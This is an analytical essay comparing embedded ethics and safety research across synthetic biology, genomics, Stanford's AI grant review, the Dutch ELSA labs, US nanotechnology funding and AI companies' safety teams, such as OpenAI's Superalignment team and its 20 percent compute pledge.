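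The failure made similar work harder elsewhere. Balmer and Bulpin write that Rabinow's name became shorthand for synthetic biologists' anxieties about what social scientists were doing in their field, and that this affected other people trying to set up collaborations. Some synthetic biologists called the book deliberately obscure, and others thought it an undignified airing of dirty laundry. Balmer and Bulpin admire the book but concede that it is demanding to read.

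SynBERC kept an ethics and policy programme after Rabinow left, but gave it a more practical purpose. Palmer and Endy (2013), in *Synthetic Biology Practices at SynBERC*, describe the programme, by then called the Practices Thrust, as a way to evaluate and guide "best practices and policies". This was closer to what the NSF had asked for. The change also put one of the centre's own leaders in charge of examining the centre.

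### Did embedding narrow ethics research in genomics?

Embedded ethics has had a quieter history in genomics. People whom Karabin and colleagues interviewed trace it to a $30 million study, from 2000 to 2006, of screening for haemochromatosis, an inherited disorder in which the body absorbs too much iron. The disorder has a fairly simple and effective treatment, so some scientists saw it as the ideal case for showing that genetic screening could improve public health.

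Ethics researchers had some influence before the study began. In 1997 the ELSI programme and the Centers for Disease Control brought together a panel of experts, who all agreed that it was too early to screen the whole population. They were unsure how common the disorder was and how often people with the gene became ill, and they worried about discrimination by employers and insurers. Their recommendations for further research helped shape the NIH's 1998 call for proposals.

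But that call also set the embedded researchers' tasks in advance. They were to find out whether people accepted screening, whether they experienced discrimination or stigma, and how the results affected them and their families. They would do this mainly through questionnaires, and only at certain stages of the study. The design left out the views of people who might have refused screening, though they were the most likely to object to it.

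Karabin and colleagues argue that researchers in this position could not effectively question whether screening, or the study itself, should go ahead. They contrast the haemochromatosis study, in which ethical and social questions were a small part of someone else's project, with the ELSI programme's earlier studies of cystic fibrosis screening, whose main purpose was to examine those questions.

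The research still contributed to guidelines that advised against screening the general population, because the medical benefits were uncertain and concerns about cost, insurance and psychological effects were unresolved. But the questionnaires showed that most participants accepted screening and that none reported discrimination, and the study's scientists took this as support for bringing genetics further into medicine. Ethics researchers who don't choose the questions or the participants may end up supplying evidence for a conclusion they would have wanted to challenge.

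The NIH genome institute later used embedded teams in other large projects, and now often makes them a condition of funding. One of these projects, a sequencing consortium, helped change doctors' guidelines on unexpected genetic findings. So embedded researchers can affect medical practice, at least on questions that clinicians already need to answer.

It is harder to show that embedding caused the narrowing. The 2000 review had found the same clinical slant in ordinary ELSI grants, so the genome institute's priorities probably influenced both kinds of research. Several of the article's authors work on ELSI and would like the field to have more freedom. Still, the 1998 call is good evidence for their argument, because it set limits on the embedded work before anyone was hired to do it.

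Karabin and colleagues also quote Simon Outram and colleagues, who say that embedded researchers are in a "peculiar and uncomfortable position". Their employers expect them to help bring genomic medicine into use and to raise problems that might delay it. *Is Real-Time ELSI Realistic?* (2020), by John Conley and colleagues, examines a related difficulty in a genomic screening project. Karabin and colleagues cite it when they say that, "in theory", embedded researchers can deal directly with scientists and so might shape a study while it is under way.

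### Stanford's review of AI grants

Stanford University tries to reach researchers early without putting an ethicist in every project. Since 2020, applicants for grants from its Institute for Human-Centered AI have had to complete an Ethics and Society Review before they receive the money.

The review fills a gap in the usual system. American universities have boards that protect people who take part in research, but Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* points out that, under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A team that trains an AI system on existing data may therefore face no ethics review, even if the system could do a lot of harm.

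Applicants write a short statement about the risks their project poses to society as a whole, to particular groups and to other countries, and how they will design the research to reduce those risks. The institute first chooses, on merit, the proposals it wants to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each one, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and send comments. The panel includes computer scientists, philosophers, historians, doctors and sociologists. It can ask a team to respond, more than once if necessary, before recommending that the institute release the money. The institute makes the final decision.

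In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller ones. It asked all six large projects and ten of the smaller ones to respond to its concerns, and in the end supported every proposal.

One of the large projects planned to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers. It also worried that a system designed to keep students engaged would learn to focus on those unlikely to drop out anyway. The team agreed to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room and to consult experts on educational equity.

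Another team wanted to detect stress in people at work, which an employer could use to spy on staff. After some discussion, the researchers promised to explain their privacy protections in every paper from the project. This is a much weaker safeguard, since an employer could use the technology without those protections.

Bernstein and colleagues, who designed and ran the review, surveyed the leaders of the 35 smaller projects. Researchers from 23 projects replied, and 58 percent of respondents said the review had influenced the design of their research. Among those the panel had asked to respond to its concerns, 67 percent said so.

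The sample is small. Stanford gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent for the main figure, and that doesn't account for the possibility that people who found the review useful were more likely to answer. If the review had no influence on any of the twelve projects with no reply, the main figure would drop to roughly 38 percent.

Self-reports are also a weak measure of influence. The respondents had recently received grants through the process and may have wanted to be positive about it. Nobody had measured their attitudes to ethics beforehand. A few had applied to the programme partly because it included the review, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most. "Influenced" could mean anything from adding a paragraph to changing the whole project.

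The interviews are more informative. Of sixteen researchers, four could name a specific change they had made. One engineer's team had rethought its main research question and made privacy the focus. Six were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the review to affect their work, and five said it had changed nothing. The sixteenth was the researcher who had already collected the data. A stronger study would have outsiders compare each original proposal with what the team did, and would include similar projects that never went through the review.

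The process has since grown to cover more than 160 proposals, 250 researchers and $67 million in research funds, according to a letter from Stanford HAI to the NSF (2024). The panel now gives applicants more guidance on common problems, as many in the first group had asked. Reviewers or applicants identified bias as a risk in 80 percent of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent and worsening inequality in 60 percent. The letter does not include a new survey of how often the review changed anyone's plans.

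It does describe a case that is better evidence than a survey answer. A team was developing an AI system to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. From an example in Stanford's instructions, the researchers realised that someone could use the system to design poisons. They offered to publicise its intended uses and monitor users, but the panel encouraged them to do more. They consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, decided the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the panel voluntarily. The panel then developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

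### The Dutch laboratories

The Dutch ELSA laboratories on AI are closer to what Rabinow had in mind, because ethicists, lawyers and engineers work together on the same systems, often with companies and citizens. Their planners knew that this could go wrong. The Netherlands AI Coalition's *ELSA Labs for Human Centric Innovation in AI* (2022) reports that researchers in Norwegian biotechnology, neuroscience and nanotechnology programmes complained that ethics was too often added to plans already made and used to win public approval. It also repeats a warning that such laboratories could become "handmaidens" of new technologies.

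At Wageningen University, one doctoral student is helping to build a tray that measures how fast people eat, while another studies the tray's ethical implications. The nutrition researcher Guido Camps explains in the Netherlands AI Coalition's *ELSA Labs magazine 2024* (2024) that concerns about privacy and consent can affect whether the engineers store the data on the device, in the cloud or not at all. The example is modest, but it shows the advantage of early advice, because settling such a question costs much less while engineers are still designing the tray than after people have bought it.

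The laboratories publish the magazine themselves, so its criticism of them is more credible than its praise. Researchers at a conference in June 2024 discussed how the laboratories tend to focus narrowly on particular applications, for example on privacy or transparency in a system that helps people make decisions. The researchers wanted to pay more attention to the market power of large technology companies and to workers losing their skills.

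Karabin and colleagues describe a similar narrowing, but here the ethicists have their own research council grants and lead some of the laboratories. So part of the problem probably comes from working on a particular product. Someone who spends four years on a smart tray will learn more about the tray than about the companies that might sell it. Funders may be starting to correct this. According to the University of Groningen's *NWO will fund ELSA Lab for Technical Industry led by UG researchers* (2025), a newer laboratory's remit includes economic as well as ethical, legal and societal aspects.

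### Why power matters more than position

Rabinow was more embedded in the science than Stanford's reviewers are. He had a core research programme, a budget and regular access to the centre's director. But the biologists could ignore him without consequence. The NSF required SynBERC to have an ethics programme, but apparently did not require anyone to act on the programme's advice, or even to answer it. When the agency did step in, it asked for new leadership of the ethics work.

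Stanford's reviewers work outside the projects they review and don't depend on the applicants for salaries or data. Researchers listen to them because funding isn't released until the review is finished. This requirement also brings in people who would not have volunteered. Among researchers whose projects passed without further questions, 37 percent said they would go through the review again only if they had to.

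The later history of Human Practices also suggests that incentives matter. iGEM adopted Rabinow and Bennett's term, made the work a criterion for its gold medal in 2008, and added a requirement for silver in 2013. Student teams that want either medal have to think about who their work might affect, regardless of their supervisors' views on anthropology. The idea has lasted longer in the competition than it did under its inventors at SynBERC, though some teams may do the work only for the medal.

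The comparison is a little unfair to Rabinow, because Stanford asked for much less. Most of its applicants had to write roughly a page and read some comments, while he wanted scientists to rethink the purpose of their work. He might have failed even with a veto over their grants, and the handbook would still have been missing.

Giving a panel the power to reject proposals also has drawbacks. One Stanford engineer who went through several rounds with the panel said the last one felt like "busy work". Some engineers worried that the panel would start to weigh social good against scientific merit, or would block research on important but uncomfortable questions. These concerns are reasonable and would become more serious if most funders adopted the same process, because a rejected team would have few other places to apply.

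But the panel seems to have got results with very little power. It could delay a grant and recommend against it, but the institute could overrule the panel. In the first year, the panel never needed to recommend a rejection. A funder could give embedded ethicists similar support by asking, before each annual payment, what they had advised and what the scientists had done about it. The scientists could still disagree, but they would have to give a reason. This only works if somebody outside the project controls the money, which is rarely the case for ethics and safety teams inside AI companies.

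## What happened when nanotechnology split hazard research from social research?

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative is the closest precedent for a government separating research on a technology's physical hazards from research on its ethical and social effects. Between 2007 and 2012, its spending on hazard research more than doubled, while its combined spending on education and social research rose by only 7 percent. Officials then dropped the budget line for education and social research.

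Nanotechnology is the control of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), where materials can behave differently than they do in bulk. Manufacturers use it in sunscreens, stain-resistant clothing and computer chips. The same unusual properties could make tiny particles harmful to inhale.

President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in his budget for 2001. Congress had given it about $20.9 billion by 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). It has no central fund. Each agency sets its own nanotechnology budget, and officials add up the figures by category. So when they split one category into two, they changed how they reported the money but did not move any of it.

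### What Congress required

The U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) required the government to set up a research programme on "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns" and integrate it with the technical work as far as possible. New interdisciplinary research centres had to do some of this work too. Officials had to consult the public, for example through citizens' panels, and report each year what they spent on these activities.

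Congress reserved a percentage of funding for the genome project's ethics programme, but not for this research. It also put environmental and ethical concerns in the same clause, so agencies could mostly comply with the law by paying for toxicology. The law also told the government to get nanotechnology into the private sector faster, and Fisher and Mahajan describe the result as "dueling technology policies".

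The Act also called for an American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center to study the technology's effects on society and anticipate problems. The NSF instead funded two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. Officials counted these as meeting the requirement, although no other agency took part. The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *Responsible Development, Social Science, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI)* (2024) puts their funding at over $23 million between 2005 and 2015. The initiative spent about $18 billion in those years, so the two centres received roughly 0.13 percent of the total.

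The centres' work went beyond purely ethical questions. *The larger world of nano* (Mody, 2008) describes a survey in which a team associated with the Santa Barbara centre asked 82 laboratories and manufacturers about the nanomaterials they made or handled. Forty-three percent said there were no special risks, and 30 percent described some. Organisations that believed there were special risks were more likely to monitor their workplaces and to have special procedures for nanomaterial waste. Toxicologists can test whether a powder damages the lungs, but finding out whether factory managers believe the result and act on it requires social research.

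Staff at the Arizona centre also tried to make laboratory scientists more responsive to public concerns. Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues (2019) review that effort in *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering*, though one co-author, David Guston, had directed the centre.

The NSF encouraged technical centres to support social research. Some brought social scientists into their organisations, but Mody reports that others did not engage constructively with them. Some directors found social science hard to evaluate, and others reportedly worried that it would draw public attention to nanotechnology's risks.

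### The two budget lines

At first, the National Nanotechnology Initiative reported hazards, education and social research as one category, called Societal Dimensions. In the December 2007 strategic plan, officials gave environmental, health and safety (EHS) research its own category, as an initiative budget page explains. Education and social research stayed together in another.

The table gives both lines by fiscal year. Figures up to 2016 come from the Congressional Research Service. The 2021 share comes from the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), a non-profit that attended the initiative's planning workshop that year. The 2023 figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* (2024), and later figures come from its *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's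 2026 Budget* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Hazard (EHS) research | Education and social research | EHS share of the whole initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $73.5 million for hazards, education and social research together | – | – |
| 2007 | $48.3 million | $39.2 million | 3.4% |
| 2008 | $67.9 million | $37.7 million | 4.4% |
| 2009 | $74.5 million | $36.8 million | 4.4% |
| 2010 | $90.2 million | $66.9 million | 4.7% |
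| 2011 | $88.0 million | $37.5 million | 4.8% |
| 2012 | $109.9 million | $41.9 million | 5.9% |
| 2013 | $115.1 million | no line | 7.4% |
| 2014 | $102.1 million | no line | 6.5% |
| 2015 (estimate) | $98.9 million | no line | 6.6% |
| 2016 (request) | $105.4 million | no line | 7.0% |
| 2021 (request) | about $52 million (implied) | no line | about 3% |
| 2023 | $52.9 million, including social research | $27.9 million, education only | 2.4%, including social research |
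| 2024 | $53.9 million, including social research | $26.6 million, education only | 2.4%, including social research |
| 2025 (estimate) | $49.1 million, including social research | $24.8 million, education only | 2.3%, including social research |
| 2026 (request) | $15.5 million, including social research | $9.1 million, education only | 1.1%, including social research |

The 2009 row leaves out one-off economic stimulus money, which added $12 million for hazards and $9 million for education and social research.

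The National Nanotechnology Initiative also published running totals of its spending since 2005. In the 2010 budget, it reported over $350 million for EHS research and over $220 million for education and social research. About three years later, its *NNI Budget* listed nearly $650 million for EHS research and more than $350 million for education and social research, increases of about $300 million and $130 million.

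Social researchers received much less than these totals suggest, because the totals include education. The education and social line averaged about $43 million a year from 2007 to 2012, while the two social science centres together received about $2.3 million a year. The NSF also paid for other social research, a network of science museums and a national centre on teaching nanoscience. The published totals don't separate spending on social research from spending on education.

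The hazard figures are disputed too. Officials claimed $68 million of EHS research for 2006. The Wilson Center's Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies checked the individual research projects and, according to Mody, found that the claim was $55 million too high and that officials had missed another $8 million of relevant work, which leaves about $21 million. For 2005, the Project counted only $11 million of "highly relevant" research, according to comments Rejeski (2006) gave the government on its behalf. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, since an agency can count a study as hazard research even if it only touches on safety.

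John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, told Congress in the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2017 Budget* that EHS activities "again" made up approximately 10 percent of the request, although the EHS line had been only 7 percent of the previous year's request. He may have included safety work that agencies reported under other headings.

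### Did social research go unfunded for a decade?

At the planning workshop in January 2021, one participant said that research on nanotechnology's ethical, legal and social implications had gone unfunded for at least a decade. IATP, which reported the remark without naming the speaker, said at least four others among the session's twenty participants also regretted the lack of research and money. The organisers had framed the session's questions entirely around EHS research.

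Taken literally, the statement is wrong, because the NSF funded the two social science centres until 2015. The participant may have meant that nobody had reserved money for the subject. IATP similarly complained in its written comments on the strategic plan that officials called this research crucial but gave it no budget lines. This complaint is closer to the truth, because social research never had its own budget line, and it lost the one it shared with education in 2014, when officials cut the categories from eight to five.

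The decline was real, though. In July 2024, the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office held a workshop in Washington to interest social scientists in nanotechnology again. It invited ten, few of whom specialised in the subject. The organisers chose them partly to attract new scholars, but also wanted to revive the initiative's networks with social scientists, which suggests that those networks had weakened. Their main example of past support was the two centres, whose NSF funding had ended nine years earlier.

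Some of what people learned at the centres survived in other fields. According to the workshop report, scholars had since applied ideas from nanotechnology to biotechnology, synthetic biology and AI. But an academic at the 2021 workshop thought the government's lack of interest had encouraged private foundations to leave social science out of nanotechnology too.

The categories based on the 2021 strategic plan put hazard and social research back together in a group called "responsible development" and keep education separate. For 2026, the White House requested 68 percent less for responsible development than agencies expected to spend in 2025, compared with 32 percent less for the whole initiative. It requested no nanotechnology money for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies dangers to workers. Actual spending may have been higher than requested,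 because Congress rejected the deep cuts to the NIH in the same budget.

### Self-replicating machines

Nanotechnology also had a catastrophic scenario, which became known as the "grey goo" problem. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined microscopic machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that if such machines escaped and kept copying themselves, they could consume living things faster than anyone could stop them. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, wrote about the danger in *Wired* in 2000, and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* is about an escaped swarm of tiny machines.

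The chemist Richard Smalley, an early supporter of the initiative, thought Drexler's machines were impossible. He argued that a machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers, because they would bring reactive molecules together mechanically. He later argued that tiny factories wouldn't have to copy themselves. That would make an accident unlikely, though someone might still build self-copying machines on purpose.

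In the 2003 Act, Congress ordered a one-time study of whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines. The subjects it listed for the study included self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress named AI "which exceeds human capacity" among the societal concerns the government should consider.

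The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, was responsible for the study and held a two-day workshop for it in March 2005. The Council published the proceedings in *A Matter of Size* (2006). The Act also called for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible for manufacturing materials and devices.

Officials never gave self-replicating machines their own budget category. That was sensible if Smalley was right, and nobody has built such a machine. But a single study leaves nobody responsible for checking later whether its answer still holds.

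Fear of catastrophe did help social research. Mody writes that the Act's requirement for work on societal dimensions was meant largely to help scientists counteract Joy and Crichton. If so, officials responded to a claim about physical danger by funding research on public attitudes, which could not show whether the danger was real. They may also have misjudged the public. One survey found that people who knew *Prey* viewed nanotechnology more positively, although they were somewhat less willing to trust its business leaders. But people who enjoy technological thrillers may already have liked nanotechnology.

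Nanotechnology's split between hazard and social research is only a partial precedent for AI. The hazard funding mostly went to research on materials that companies were already making or selling. That research resembles AI safety research in its technical methods, but it was not concerned with catastrophe.

### Did the split cause the divergence?

The separate budget line probably didn't cause the rise in hazard spending, which had begun before officials created it. Fiscal year 2008 was already under way when the new strategic plan appeared in December 2007, so agencies had planned much of that year's spending without it. Yet spending on environmental, health and safety research rose by 41 percent in 2008. Even this increase may be partly an accounting effect, because the National Nanotechnology Initiative warned that the NIH had changed how it assigned projects to categories, and the NIH's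 reported nanotechnology spending jumped from $215 million to $305 million that year.

Outside pressure for more hazard research had also begun before the split. By the end of 2006, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies had published its count of relevant projects and a research strategy by its chief science adviser, Andrew Maynard. This pressure may explain both why agencies spent more on hazards and why officials began reporting that spending separately.

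Regulators had a more obvious use for toxicity data than for most findings in social research, because they can't set a sensible exposure limit without knowing what dose is harmful. In a recent example, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Environmental Protection Agency, NIOSH and the government's standards institute have worked together to find out what particles 3D printers give off and whether they are toxic. In inhalation studies published in 2023 and 2024, NIOSH found no significant lung damage from low concentrations of one plastic's emissions, but did find effects on the hormonal and nervous systems. It has also published a guide to safe 3D printing.

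Hazard research also had stronger support within the government. Sixteen agencies belonged to a working group on it, and the National Science and Technology Council expected the initiative's hazard research to help with regulatory decisions, but officials abolished the working group on public engagement. In 2016 the coordinator for environmental, health and safety research came from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, while the coordinator for education and societal dimensions came from the Treasury.

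However, regulators' own budgets account for less than half of the growth in EHS spending, which rose by $61.6 million between 2007 and 2012. Over the same period, the combined nanotechnology budgets of the EPA, the Food and Drug Administration, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and NIOSH rose by $28.2 million. Even if all of that increase went to hazard research, other agencies must have supplied the rest of the new money. They may have been trying to meet the regulators' needs, but they also had other reasons.

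Mody's suggested explanation is that many scientists and officials expected nanotechnology to face the same public backlash as genetically modified crops, and believed that backlash had been about toxicity. Mody thinks they misread it, because historical and sociological studies trace much of the opposition to distrust of companies and regulators. He also thinks natural scientists tend to concentrate on risks they can investigate in a laboratory.

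The public had different worries. A 2007 survey asked 1,015 American adults and 363 leading nanotechnology researchers what the technology might lead to:

| Possible effect | Public | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 30% |
| Loss of US jobs | 38% | 6% |
| An arms race | 33% | 15% |
| New health problems | 20% | 30% |

If officials had followed these answers, they would have spent more on social research. Historians like Mody would have benefited, but the survey supports his view that toxicity was not the public's main concern.

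A separate budget line did not protect hazard research for long. Its share fell from 7 percent in the 2016 request to about 3 percent in 2021. The EPA's nanotechnology budget also fell, from $15.3 million in the 2016 request to $4.3 million in 2024. Regulators may have needed less new data by then, or the government may have cared less about regulation, but the budget figures alone don't show which.

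The separate lines made the spending easier to follow. From 2007 to 2012, they showed hazard research growing much faster than education and social research. The arrangement may also have made social research easier to drop. When officials revised the categories in 2014, partly to emphasize applications, hazard research kept its own line and several regulators had a direct interest in it, while social research had to share a line with education and depended heavily on the NSF. Under today's combined category, agencies could move all their social research money to hazard research without changing the published total.

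## What has happened to protected safety and ethics work inside AI companies?

AI companies can close a safety or ethics team whenever they like, because no law guarantees these teams minimum funding the way a law has for genome ethics since 1993. Between 2020 and 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI broke up such teams or forced out their leaders. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year, even though the company had publicly promised it resources.

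### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute, the computing power used to train, run and study AI. The team therefore needed chips at least as much as salaries. OpenAI promised that over those four years it would spend 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" on the problem.

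For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never got close to 20 percent. The team received a far smaller amount through OpenAI's regular quarterly compute budgets. Researchers could also request extra "flex" compute between the quarterly meetings, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

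The pledge apparently wasn't treated as binding in these meetings, so the team depended on someone senior to argue its case. According to Kahn's sources, only Sutskever had enough influence to do so. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five people told Kahn that the team found it harder to get compute after that, though another said the team had had trouble from the start.

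The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. But one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. When Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs.

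Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said they wanted to put more emphasis on testing the models the company was developing, and less on theories about how to make much more powerful ones safe. That may have been a sensible research decision, but less than a year earlier OpenAI had promised the compute specifically for the problem of superintelligence.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have resented losing their team. OpenAI didn't answer his questions. But Leike complained publicly about compute, and OpenAI's exit agreements gave former staff a strong reason to keep quiet. People who left had to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about this clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was fixing the paperwork. University researchers with ELSI grants didn't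 risk their savings when they criticised the genome project.

### How much had OpenAI promised?

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to count the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for the first three years, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

To compare these readings, suppose that all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work in a year. Alignment would get 80 units over four years under the most generous reading and 20 under the other two. Under the last reading, OpenAI had to give the team only one or two units in the first year and could have refused most of the team's requests without breaking the promise.

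All three readings also depend on the words "to date", which fixed the amount pledged while OpenAI's total kept growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly a fourfold increase each year. The table assumes the same growth for all four years of the pledge, starting from 100 units in the first year. The percentages are shares of OpenAI's total compute in each year.

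| Year beginning | OpenAI's total | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit for three years, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| July 2024 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| July 2025 | 1,600 | 1.25% | 0.31% | 0.06% |
| July 2026 | 6,400 | 0.31% | 0.08% | 0.27% |
| All four years | 8,500 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Even on the most generous reading, alignment would get less than 1 percent of the compute OpenAI used over the period. If the total only doubled each year, its share would be about 5 percent. OpenAI may also have counted contracts for chips it did not yet have as "secured" compute, and a larger starting stock would raise all the shares.

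Many people understood the pledge as a fifth of everything OpenAI used. On the table's assumptions, that would be 1,700 units, 85 times the two smaller readings. In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI how it would dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if it would not, what the percentage was, in a letter posted by Senator Schatz's office. OpenAI replied that it had committed to dedicate at least 20 percent of the compute it "had secured" to safety work over several years, across the company rather than to one team. It said it was keeping that commitment but gave no current percentage.

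OpenAI had some basis for this answer, since the original announcement said that many teams would contribute. But the announcement promised the compute for aligning superintelligent AI, and said the new team's work would add to existing work on misuse, disinformation, bias, discrimination and the safety of ChatGPT. If OpenAI can count that existing work towards the 20 percent, it can meet part of the pledge with work it was already doing. The announcement also set aside no compute for those problems, most of which belong to AI ethics.

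It is hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since the four years don't end until July 2027 and the company could in theory supply the compute just before then. The vague wording was a large part of the difficulty. In a useful pledge, OpenAI would have named the year's total compute as the base, specified which work counted, and set an amount for each year.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Ethics teams at other companies had no comparable pledge. The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's team. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper Gebru wrote with colleagues, discussed the risks of large language models. In late 2020, managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. In February 2021, Google dismissed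 Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files outside its systems.

Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said that the paper ignored relevant research on reducing the energy use and bias of these models. Many papers have such gaps, and an academic conference accepted this one. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a review for papers on sensitive topics and, in at least three cases, had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. Those requests are much closer to Collins's veto of the ELSI anthology than to ordinary quality control.

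Gebru's departure did not save Google money. In May 2021 the company announced plans to double its AI ethics research staff to 200. A guaranteed budget wouldn't have protected her, because the dispute was over who could approve a paper.

The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles on responsible AI. The team had about thirty people in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven. A vice president told staff at the time that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate office that writes its responsible AI rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across the company.

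Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in 2022. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI products, saying this would bring them closer to the development of its technology.

Meta's explanation is the usual argument for embedding ethics specialists in product teams, and it has some merit. But these specialists report to managers who want to launch the product, and they have no separate team to turn to if those managers ignore their advice. Meta's reorganisation gave its ethics staff better access to engineers, but it did not let them hold up a project's funding, as Stanford's reviewers could.

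OpenAI has since broken up more teams. In 2016, Miles Brundage urged public agencies to earmark money for the ethics and safety of AI. He later became OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for highly capable AI. He left in October 2024, and the company moved his team's members to other groups. He wanted more freedom to publish, and said it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there.

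In early 2026 OpenAI also disbanded a seven-person team that promoted its stated mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Because this team's main job was not technical research, its loss is much weaker evidence of a retreat from safety than the loss of the Superalignment team.

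None of these closures proves that a company now does less safety or ethics work in total. Microsoft could have closed one team while hiring more people elsewhere, as it said it did. Outsiders can't check such statements unless companies publish comparable figures on staff and spending, which they have only recently begun to do.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

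This 6 percent share is close to the genome institute's 5 percent, but the budget is much larger. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development in 2025. If half of Anthropic's spending did too, 6 percent of that half would be about $300 million in three months. ELSI took until 2014 to spend $317 million. The comparison makes Anthropic look a little better than it should, because chips cost far more than social scientists and some of its safety work probably also makes its products easier to sell.

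One week may not be typical either. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to change if AI developers agreed to slow down together. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company, with access to internal data, and monitor measurements like this one. Compute is easier to check than most spending. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers it among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. The evaluators would still have to decide which computing jobs count as safety.

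OpenAI's main disclosure concerns safety monitoring rather than research. In August 2026, after pausing some of its training, the company said that new monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The number happens to match the 2023 pledge, but that pledge was for research on how to align much more powerful AI systems. Under the broad definition in its reply to the senators, OpenAI could arguably count both the monitoring and the research.

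Figures aren't available from every company, so researchers have tried to estimate the effort from publications. An analysis from January 2026, *How much of AI labs research is safety*, used an AI model to sort the titles of research by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind into safety and other work. It warns against comparing the companies directly, because listing a paper in an index is different from putting a post on a company's front page. A more basic weakness of publication counts is that a company's safety share will look high, however little it spends on safety, if it publishes all its safety research but keeps its best capability research secret.

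Other voluntary promises have weakened. Anthropic once said it would stop training an AI model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be sure the model was safe. It has replaced that rule with more flexible responses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in "unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". This is a fair point, and it also applies to compute. A company that gives a fifth of its chips to alignment has fewer left for its next product, which puts it at a disadvantage unless its rivals have to do the same.

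The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, concluded in July 2026 that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute wants stricter regulation, so it grades companies against a demanding standard.

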